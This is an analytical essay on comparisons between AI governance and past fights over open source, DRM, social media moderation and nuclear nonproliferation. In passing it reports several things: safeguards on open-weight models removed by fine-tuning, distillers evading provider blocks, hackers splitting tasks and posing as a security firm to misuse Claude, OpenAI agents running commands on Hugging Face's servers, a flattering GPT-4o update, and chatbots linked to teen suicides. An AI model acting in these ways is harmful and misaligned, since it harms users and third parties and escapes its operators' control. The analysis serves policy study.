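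*Untangling AI Openness* gives a commercial explanation for the earlier enthusiasm. Free models hurt rivals such as OpenAI that charged for theirs, and got outside developers to build tools around Llama. Linux has corporate backers with similar motives, and by 2020 nearly half of the contributors to open-source projects contributed as part of their jobs. But if Intel lost interest in Linux, AMD and thousands of others would carry on, because they have the source and know how to change it, whereas nobody else can make the next Llama if Meta stops publishing its best models. The Linux comparison fails as a prediction mainly because Linux had a community to keep it going, while each new open model depends on a company with a very large budget choosing to give it away.

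The European Union wrote the comparison between open-source software and open AI models into law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's structure and use. The idea comes from software, where anyone who has the source code can learn from it most of what would be in the documentation.

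Model weights reveal far less than source code, and the EU AI Act partly accounts for this by requiring even developers who qualify for its open-source exemption to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Nobel and colleagues object that the Act is vague about licences and still rewards developers who disclose neither their training data nor their fine-tuning methods. The European Commission cleared up some of the vagueness in its July 2025 guidelines, which say that a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's does.

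The exemption also stops at models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model that Zuckerberg launched with the Linux comparison is nearly four times over the limit. The Act treats small open models like open-source software and the largest ones much like closed models. Dropping the comparison for the largest models is sensible, but some of the duties that then apply are hard to fit to open models. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that has published the weights can't see most incidents, and protecting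 the weights from theft is pointless when anyone can already download them.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar problem. Nobel and colleagues argue that it would have required safeguards that no developer can maintain once a model's weights are public, and so would in effect have banned open release of the largest models. Governments restricted some open-source programs, such as those for encryption and unlocking DVDs, but none came close to outlawing open-source software as a whole.

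## Digital rights management

One of the programs that governments restricted was for unlocking DVDs. Film studios began selling films on DVD in 1997, once they had copy protection they trusted, the Content Scramble System (CSS). CSS scrambled the film on each disc. Companies that made DVD players paid a fee for the keys that unscrambled it and promised to keep them secret.

The keys for unscrambling DVDs stayed secret for about two years, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player and found the keys inside. Johansen apparently wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. He wrote a program called DeCSS that let anyone save an unscrambled film to a hard drive, and by the end of the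 year hundreds of websites were posting it.

With digital rights management (DRM), a film studio tries to restrict the same customers it sells to. A customer's player can't show the film without the key, so the studio has to supply the encrypted film and the key together and hope that nobody extracts the key. Encrypted email doesn't have this problem, because the sender and recipient both want to keep a third person out, and only they need the key.

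Even an unbreakable lock would not have stopped copying, because a film has to appear on a screen, where anyone can record it with a camcorder. The judges in *Corley* noted that people could quote from a film this way without breaking the lock.

### The darknet argument

In 2002, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why one skilled customer could undo copy protection for everyone. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share files, from online services to handing a friend a disc. They assumed that some users will always get any widely distributed film or song in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, copy protection can only delay the first unprotected copy, because later copies are made from that one and are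 also unprotected.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" calls a copy-protection system weak if it is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that whatever unlocks one customer's player unlocks everyone's. Its example is CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. A stronger system gives each player its own secrets, so breaking one player doesn't help anyone break another. But the owner of a broken player can still put unlocked films online.

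Their conclusion was more careful than "DRM always fails". They wrote that even a weak lock would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, because most people would never come across a copy. Lawyers had already been able to shut down central music sites and the file-sharing service Napster because each depended on a server or an index that somebody ran. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing among friends to continue out of sight. They also excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument, since the owners of such secrets don't distribute them to millions of strangers.

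### The law against breaking locks

Congress had tried to help the studios with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 bans breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. The law also makes exceptions for encryption research and for making programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt people from the first ban if it is hurting their lawful uses.

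Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS in November 1999 with an article about how the lock had failed. Eight studios sued him. The judges agreed that DeCSS was partly speech, since programmers could learn from it, but they let Congress regulate what it did when someone ran it. They compared it to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. They also quoted the trial judge's comparison with book piracy. A book pirate needs a printing press, which the copyright owner can trace and shut down, but everyone who receives DeCSS can pass on perfect copies.

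The judges and the Microsoft engineers therefore agreed on the facts. The engineers concluded that sellers would have to accept copying, while the judges concluded that the law could intervene before the tool spread. People who argue about open-weight models are similarly divided over how to respond to the fact that nobody can recall them.

Corley's lawyers compared linking to a site that carried DeCSS with printing the address of a bookshop that sold obscene books. The judges replied that the analogy, like many in law, was "helpful primarily in identifying characteristics that distinguish it" from the case. A court can close a bookshop before it has sold many books, but a file posted online can spread worldwide before a court can act.

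The ruling did not get rid of DeCSS, which people even printed on T-shirts, but it helped keep DVD-copying software out of ordinary shops. In 2009, for example, a court stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer. The law also hindered research. In 2000 the music industry invited hackers to attack four watermarks it was considering for songs, and Edward Felten's team at Princeton reported defeating all four. After receiving a letter warning him about the Act, Felten withdrew his paper from a conference and didn't present it until months later.

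### What "DRM always fails" leaves out

DVDs made the studios a lot of money even though the copy protection had failed. By 2000 they brought in about 35% of one studio's worldwide revenue from distributing films, and sales kept growing for years. Downloading a film could take hours, even on a fast university network, while renting one cost a few dollars.

Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with piracy on price and convenience, because buyers value a locked song less than a free unlocked copy. Music shops eventually took that advice and dropped the locks from downloads. Streaming services then brought the locks back, and subscribers accept them because the services are cheap and easy to use. Netflix has more than 300 million subscribers, even though its programmes often appear on pirate sites within hours.

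Copy protection on games consoles lasted longer because one company designs the hardware, the software and the online service. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, and hackers did not seriously break its protection until 2010, when they found that Sony had reused a number that should have been random each time. Console makers can also punish people who break the protection. In 2009 Microsoft reportedly banned up to a million modified Xbox 360s from its online service.

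Copy protection can be worth having even if it fails within months. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 PC games that used a protection system called Denuvo. He estimated that a crack in the first week cost a game about a fifth of its revenue, while a crack after twelve weeks cost almost nothing, because most people willing to pay had already bought the game.

The record supports a narrower claim, that DRM cannot keep a popular work from people determined to copy it. Anyone applying that claim to AI has to check each part of it separately.

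| AI case | Does the user hold both the lock and what it protects? | Can one break supply everyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards in an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, because anyone can share the altered model |
| Weights on a provider's servers | No | Only after a theft or leak |
| Watermarks on AI output | The user holds the marked file, but may not hold the detector | Often, because people can share removal tools |
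| Distillation | No, the user gets only answers | Partly, because people can share the answers they collect |

### Safeguards the user holds

A developer that publishes a model's weights hands over the model and its safeguards together, much as the studios did with films and keys. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the model, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Defenders can only hope to make removing safeguards too burdensome. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist, so someone who wants one doesn't need the skill to make it. Unlike Sony or Microsoft, the developer can't ban or update the modified copies.

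Removing dangerous material from the training data works differently, because a model doesn't have to contain detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses the way a DVD has to contain the film. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove such material. The models resisted attempts to teach it back through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring it back either. Filtering is much stronger protection than a refusal, but someone with more data and patience could fine-tune the model further. A filtered model can also still make some use of the material if a user supplies it.

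Filtering training data seems to work best for whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it gave little lasting protection against toxic language or narrower scientific topics, and one in which it was ineffective on gpt-oss. It may help little against hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

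The DRM comparison therefore holds for refusals and add-on filters, but is much weaker for knowledge the model never had. Where it holds, breaking the protection can matter more for AI than it did for films. A studio could lose sales to thousands of pirates and still make a profit, but one person with an altered model may be enough to cause threshold harm. Delay is also worth less for AI, because a game needs protection only until its early buyers have paid, whereas a dangerous ability stays dangerous until defenders have prepared for it.

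Not every open release is dangerous, since most models may lack the knowledge to add much risk. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some might enable acute misuse even with safeguards, and that it is unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a modified model could do. A developer that wants to rely on safeguards would have to make that estimate before publishing the weights.

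### Weights the user never holds

Muffett cited ripped films as evidence that guarding model weights is pointless. The comparison fails for a hosted model because studios had to send every customer a copy of the film, whereas the model's provider sends only answers. The weights are the kind of industrial secret that Biddle and colleagues excluded from their analysis.

A better comparison is with a film that leaks before its release. In 2009 someone put an unfinished copy of *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* online a month before the film reached cinemas. It was leaked by a person with access to the film, not by a customer who had broken its copy protection. Studios try to prevent such leaks by limiting who has a copy, and most films reach cinemas without leaking.

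AI developers can do the same, but a leak becomes more likely as more people have copies. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A model that stays on a few well-guarded servers is harder to steal, though RAND was concerned that a capable state might still manage it. If a thief then published the weights, the darknet argument would fully apply, so the history of DRM is a reason to guard weights more carefully.

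*Wolverine* still earned about $373 million despite the leak. An AI developer might also survive commercially if its weights leaked, but that would matter little if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

### What it costs to use a copy

Biddle and colleagues listed several things a darknet needs, including cheap devices on which everyone can play the copies. By 2002 any home computer could play a song, but no cheap device can run the largest AI models. Someone with a connection of one gigabit a second could download the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights in about three hours, no longer than a film took to download in 2000. But the chips needed to run the model cost several hundred thousand dollars.

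This barrier would stop a bored teenager but not a company or a government. People can also rent the chips by the hour, but then the data-centre owner at least knows who is paying. The music industry had no such intermediary, because its customers already owned the players.

The hardware barrier is lower for smaller models, and it falls over time. Leicht expects that, unless governments intervene, open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's best models. If he is right, the cost of hardware only delays the problem the studios had.

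### Watermarks and labels

The music industry once hoped to build watermark detectors into every player. If a player detected a hidden mark in a song, it would play the song only with a licence. Biddle and colleagues expected this to fail because customers would prefer players without detectors, simple changes to a file could remove the mark, and somebody would soon extract the secret key that every detector needed.

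AI developers use watermarks for a different purpose, to help people tell whether a model made something. Developers can protect the key by keeping the detector on their own servers, and nobody has to buy a device with restricted functions, but the marks are still fragile.

Watermarks for text show why. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a scheme that, in simplified form, uses a secret key to call half of all words "green". When several words would do, the model leans towards a green one. An ordinary text of 200 words has about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of

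√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7

A watermarked text might have 140 green words, which is nearly six standard deviations above average and almost impossible by chance. If someone who doesn't know the key rewrites half of the words, about 70 green words remain in the untouched half and about 50 appear by chance in the other, for a total of 120. That is less than three standard deviations above average, so a detector that requires four, to avoid flagging innocent writers, would miss it.

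Provenance labels are signed records, attached to a file, of where it came from. They are easier to lose than watermarks, since a screenshot of a labelled picture has no label. People who run an open-weight model themselves can often leave out the watermark.

Biddle and colleagues were more hopeful about marks that identify the buyer of each copy. The seller can keep the detection method secret, so a pirate can't be sure that the mark is gone. AI developers could keep their detectors private for the same reason, but then a newspaper or a teacher couldn't use them. If anyone can use the detector, a forger can keep changing a picture until the detector no longer flags it.

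The DRM comparison holds when a mark is meant to identify AI output that someone wants to pass off as human-made. Such marks can still identify the output of the many people who don't bother to remove them, which is useful against proportional harm. The comparison fails when a label is meant to prove that something is genuine. A news agency that signs its photographs wants readers to see the label, and a forger can't sign a different picture as the agency without its private key. PGP already offered ordinary digital signatures of this kind in the 1990s. Readers still have to remember that a photo without a label may also be genuine.

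### Distillation

Customers must be able to read a hosted model's answers, just as viewers must be able to see a film, so they can save the answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Moonshot had allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

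The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly avoided detection by using fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, the requests automatically took another. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way.

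China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. It did not answer the claims about particular companies, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

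The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation is common and object to the scale and the deception, while the commerce ministry defended the technique. A company may distil its own models, or another company's if the licence allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does so may be breaking a contract. Section 1201 would be hard to use against distillation, because it protects copyrighted works and American law generally denies copyright to text generated entirely by a machine. AI companies would also be in an awkward position as plaintiffs, since authors and artists are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work.

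Filming a screen captures the whole film, slightly blurred, while saving a model's answers captures examples of what it can do, which are of use only to someone with another model, chips and engineers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to improve an Alibaba model that already had 72 billion parameters. Distillation can pass on selected skills cheaply, but not everything a leading model can do. Online games may be a closer comparison. Fans of *World of Warcraft* never had the software on its maker's servers, so they wrote an imitation by studying what the servers sent to players.

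Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The advisory can't settle this, because a list of who collected which answers doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without those answers. Fable 5 was on sale for less than three weeks before Kimi K3's launch, so it could have influenced only a late part of that model's training.

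As with DRM, a provider can't sell answers and also prevent customers from recording them. But the recording isn't as good as the original, and a provider can slow the copying by limiting how much each customer uses, checking who customers are and closing suspicious accounts. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that better detection would make it harder for distillers to keep up, according to Axios. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The advisory, issued four months later, described companies that were still switching routes when blocked, which supports Uren's view so far.

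The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This might spoil the training data, but The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too. Those customers would not be told, whereas people who bought locked songs could at least see the lock.

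## Social media moderation

The fight over social media is about how companies run services that billions of people already use, whereas the fights over encryption, open source and copy protection were mostly about who could get a technology. Some people conclude from the social media fight that governments should regulate AI early, because they regulated social media too late. Others expect rules about AI's answers to turn into censorship, as they think moderation did. Lawyers argue about whether a company should be legally responsible for harmful words on its service. Someone who believes both that Congress was too slow and that moderators removed too much has to decide which experience matters more for AI.

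### Whether regulators came too late

When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told him that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the risks became real. Republicans used the comparison too. When the Senate considered a long moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Marsha Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online, so it should not stop states from protecting people. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

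David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the senators' problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

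Collingridge thought early regulators would usually guess wrong, as the commission did. He therefore recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Applied to AI, his advice favours hosted models over open weights, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model. It also favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

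The senators' lesson also assumes that an earlier rule would have worked, and the evidence for that is mixed. Congress did legislate early. In 1996 it protected websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts, and in 1998 it required companies to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. Social networks responded by setting a minimum age of 13, and children lied about their age. In a 2011 survey led by the researcher danah boyd, 55% of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and many of those parents had helped create it.

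Social media probably did some harm from the start. Facebook reached American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006, and three economists, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, found that students' mental health worsened when it arrived. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. But this does not show which rule would have helped. A popular proposal is to make platforms show posts in chronological order instead of letting an algorithm choose. Researchers tried this on thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not measurably change, and they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

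A 2017 German law that fined platforms for leaving up illegal posts worked better. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory. Hate crimes against refugees also fell where the far right used social media most, though only by 1% for each standard deviation of that use.

In hindsight, the best early rule may have been one that gave researchers access to the platforms' data, because researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. The counterpart for AI would be a duty to report incidents and test results. The history of social media gives weaker support for licensing AI models, because licensing requires regulators to know in advance which models are dangerous. Threshold harm is a separate reason to act early, since the first clear evidence of it could be a catastrophe, but social media's history is no guide to it.

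An early American law might also have been challenged in court. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, as Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported.

### Whether it is a moral panic

Critics of early regulation reply that adults have panicked about every new medium, from comic books to video games. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech group FIRE, describes a case, dismissed by the courts, in which a mother sued the makers of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide. She said he could no longer separate the game from reality, which is close to what some parents now say about chatbots.

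This is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it is itself an argument from analogy. The list of past cases is also biased, because it leaves out fears that turned out to be justified, such as the fear of leaded petrol. The comparison with the game overlooks that its rule books were the same for every player, whereas a chatbot answers one particular child, often after the child has described being in danger. The provider may also have a record of the conversation, in which case a court could read what the chatbot wrote instead of guessing at its influence.

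Courts have given critics of social media some support. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But a California appeals court refused in November to revive four school districts' claims, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported. The jury's verdict doesn't settle the scientific debate, but it shows that old negligence law could apply to the platforms without a new statute. That makes it less clear that legislators had missed their only chance.

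### The fear of censorship

In 2021 White House officials pressed social networks to remove false claims about Covid-19. Facebook banned posts claiming that people had made the virus, then lifted the ban in May, when President Biden ordered an inquiry into where the virus came from. Many conservatives concluded that moderation lets officials and a few companies decide which opinions people may express. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the pressure without ruling on whether the pressure was lawful, because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials had caused them harm.

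President Trump applied this lesson to AI in July 2025, in an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. It applies just to government purchases, and requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them. A company can satisfy much of this by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

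The comparison partly holds because a few companies decide what the most popular chatbots will discuss. In a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, Republicans and Democrats alike saw most leading models' answers to political questions as left-leaning. Officials also have leverage over these companies, and the order adds to it by giving them a say in what counts as neutral. A company that sells to the government has a reason to change the model that everyone else uses. One critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that, without constitutional protection for chatbots' output, a government could allow only answers that recognise two genders.

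The comparison fails when people treat every chatbot refusal as the suppression of an opinion. When Facebook deleted a post about the origin of COVID-19, it stopped someone from telling others what they thought. A user can still express any view about viruses after a chatbot refuses to explain how to make one more contagious. A refusal can be a mistake without having anything to do with the user's opinions, as it was when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators.

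Neutrality is also harder for a chatbot than for a social network. A network can carry posts for and against abortion, but a chatbot asked whether abortion is wrong has to write its own reply, and some people will see a refusal to take sides as taking one.

### Section 230 and who answers for the words

American law also distinguishes between hosting words and writing them. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it removed other posts and so behaved like a publisher. Four years earlier, a service that left everything up had escaped liability. Congress did not want to punish companies for moderating, so in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main rule bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider".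 If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Meta.

Section 230 is hard to apply to chatbots because it protects a service only from liability for information provided by "another" provider. The law counts anyone who helps to create information, even in part, as its provider. If a user asks a chatbot about a neighbour and it invents a criminal conviction, no other person supplied that information. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect the makers of chatbots. Character.AI did not claim the law's protection when a mother sued over her son's death, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from that protection.

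Many uses of AI fall between hosting a post and composing an answer. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide for platforms by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how courts have treated several of these uses.

| What the company does | Who wrote the words | Does Section 230 protect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts a user's post | The user | Yes |
| Uses AI to find and remove posts | The user | Yes, according to one federal court |
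| Recommends a post to people likely to watch it | The user | Appeals courts disagree |
| Uses AI to improve an advertiser's text | The advertiser and the AI | It depends on how much the AI contributed |
| Uses AI to summarise customers' reviews | The AI, from customers' words | Undecided |
| Offers a chatbot that composes answers | Mostly the AI | Probably not |

The user's role in producing the output complicates the last row. Someone who spends an hour tricking a chatbot into defaming a neighbour has contributed much to the resulting statement. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested, according to Reason, that courts could end up treating the user and the model as something like co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

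Social networks are losing some of this protection too. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2026 that Section 230 does not protect Meta from claims that it designed Instagram to exploit children's weaknesses or misled people about the app's safety. Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, objects that the judges interpreted the statute from scratch even though courts had already decided more than a thousand cases under it.

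A company that Section 230 does not protect has one fewer defence, but it is not automatically liable. A plaintiff still has to prove a claim such as negligence, a defective product or defamation, and the company can still argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words.

### Speech or product

Character.AI made that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters, and had messaged one of them moments before his death. The company compared its chatbots with characters in video games and with people on social media, since courts had protected speech in both.

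Judge Anne Conway replied that the question was how a chatbot resembles those media, not whether it does. In effect, she was asking for the determining relation. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas, and it protects a social network's choice of posts because that choice is expressive. The company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Conway let the company argue on behalf of its users, who may have a right to receive those words, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the words were speech.

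She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The distinction matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either conclusion, as Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*.

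Other courts have treated a chatbot's output much like a publisher's words. In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge dismissed a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. She applied ordinary defamation law and found no defamatory meaning, insufficient fault and no recoverable damages. In July 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a claim against Google over its chatbot's false accusations that he had committed sexual assault.

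Many more cases are pending. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A federal judge has allowed another case, over a murder and suicide, to go ahead, but he decided only that it could run alongside a similar case in a state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. The rulings so far leave open whether a chatbot's words are speech.

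Tone compares AI answers to an encyclopedia that identified poisonous mushrooms as safe. Two people who ate them needed liver transplants and sued. The court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product, because the threat of lawsuits would discourage people from writing about anything risky. Tone expects AI developers to react to that threat even more bluntly, by blocking whole subjects, because they can't review every answer in advance.

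The mushroom case is a good guide to general information but a weaker one to a long conversation, because the encyclopedia's publisher knew nothing about the two readers. OpenAI has defended itself over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine by saying that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also says he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. Those points may help its case on causation, but the warnings also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger.

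Dobson Santiago thinks the First Amendment should cover a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive information, but that its design should remain open to regulation. He admits that output and design are hard to separate. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective regardless of any words printed on it, but if a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate messages, the defect consists of the messages.

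Plaintiffs may not need to win this argument. The California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent even though the court had refused to treat the platforms' features as products. States have taken another route. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. The main claim is that OpenAI falsely told the public its products were safe, which concerns the company's own statements and not only the chatbot's.

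### When people picture AI safety as filtering posts

Moderators judge posts and tolerate some mistakes. In late 2021 Facebook estimated that about three in every 10,000 views of content were views of hate speech, and it counted the falling rate as progress. This rate is a sensible measure of proportional harm, but a low error rate can still leave a high risk of threshold harm. Someone who thinks of AI safety as a larger version of moderation will ask how many bad answers get through and whether the filter favours one political side. These questions are reasonable, but they leave out a good deal, including the risk of threshold harm.

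Filters that judge each answer separately miss harm spread over many answers. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025 split their attack into small tasks that looked innocent, and told the model it was working for a security company. Such a filter would have found little to block. It would also find little to block in a companion chatbot that encourages dependence over thousands of mild messages.

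Agents are a bigger problem for this comparison because, unlike posts, they can do harm without anyone reading what they write. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face by running commands on its servers, and removing words from a user's screen would not have stopped them. Software can monitor commands too, but it has to determine whether the agent has permission to run them, which is a different task from determining whether a post is hateful. Even Tone, who wants strong protection for chatbots' words, accepts that a case like the Hugging Face break-in might not involve speech. In August 2026 a federal appeals court indicated that American hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one who gains access to a computer, though Techdirt notes that the hard part is working out which person.

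Moderation also begins only when someone publishes something, but OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Techdirt adds that Anthropic soon admitted its own models had done something similar during security tests. A rule that covered only what the public sees would not have applied to either incident. Iowa's lawsuit is unusual because it includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

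Sampling a model's answers is also a poor way to measure what it can do. A large random sample of posts can show how much hate speech a social network carries. But a random sample of a model's answers may contain no working attack code because safeguards blocked it, and someone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights could still use the model to write some. Testers therefore weaken the safeguards and try hard to bring out the dangerous behaviour. A test for political bias doesn't measure this ability, since a politically neutral model could still help someone break into a hospital's network.

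### Where the comparison fits

The comparison works best for companion chatbots. A social media feed learns which posts keep people watching, whether or not those posts are good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In both cases a company trained a system on people's immediate reactions, and the resulting behaviour harmed some of them. This causal link justifies the comparison, and the state lawsuits against OpenAI rely on it when they accuse the company of using flattery and imitation emotions to keep people engaged.

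Rules for minors transfer well for the same reason. In November 2026 lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google. The lawyers' own account, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), says that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Google's Gemini chatbot on a school laptop, and that it helped her plan her suicide. One of her claims relies on a California law on companion chatbots that took effect this year. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are children to take a break.

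The comparison also holds for political persuasion, because its harm grows with the number of people it reaches. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Political advertising on social media raised similar worries, and some of the remedies, such as telling people who is trying to influence them, could also apply to chatbots.

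Fake images usually spread through social networks, so moderation applies to them directly. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Removal helps the victim even if the image came from an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, though people may already have saved copies.

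Social media regulation has also produced procedures that AI providers could copy. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post, let users appeal, and publish regular reports on their moderation. The provider of a hosted model could explain why it blocked a request, have a person review the decision, and report how often its filters stop harmless work. A quick appeal could have helped Hugging Face's investigators in July, though they would still have had to send their attack logs to another company.

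## Nuclear nonproliferation

The nuclear comparison appeals to many people who want AI controlled because, unlike the encryption and copy protection comparisons, it involves controls that mostly worked. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a document from the early 1960s in which Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, predicted that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as the cost fell. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

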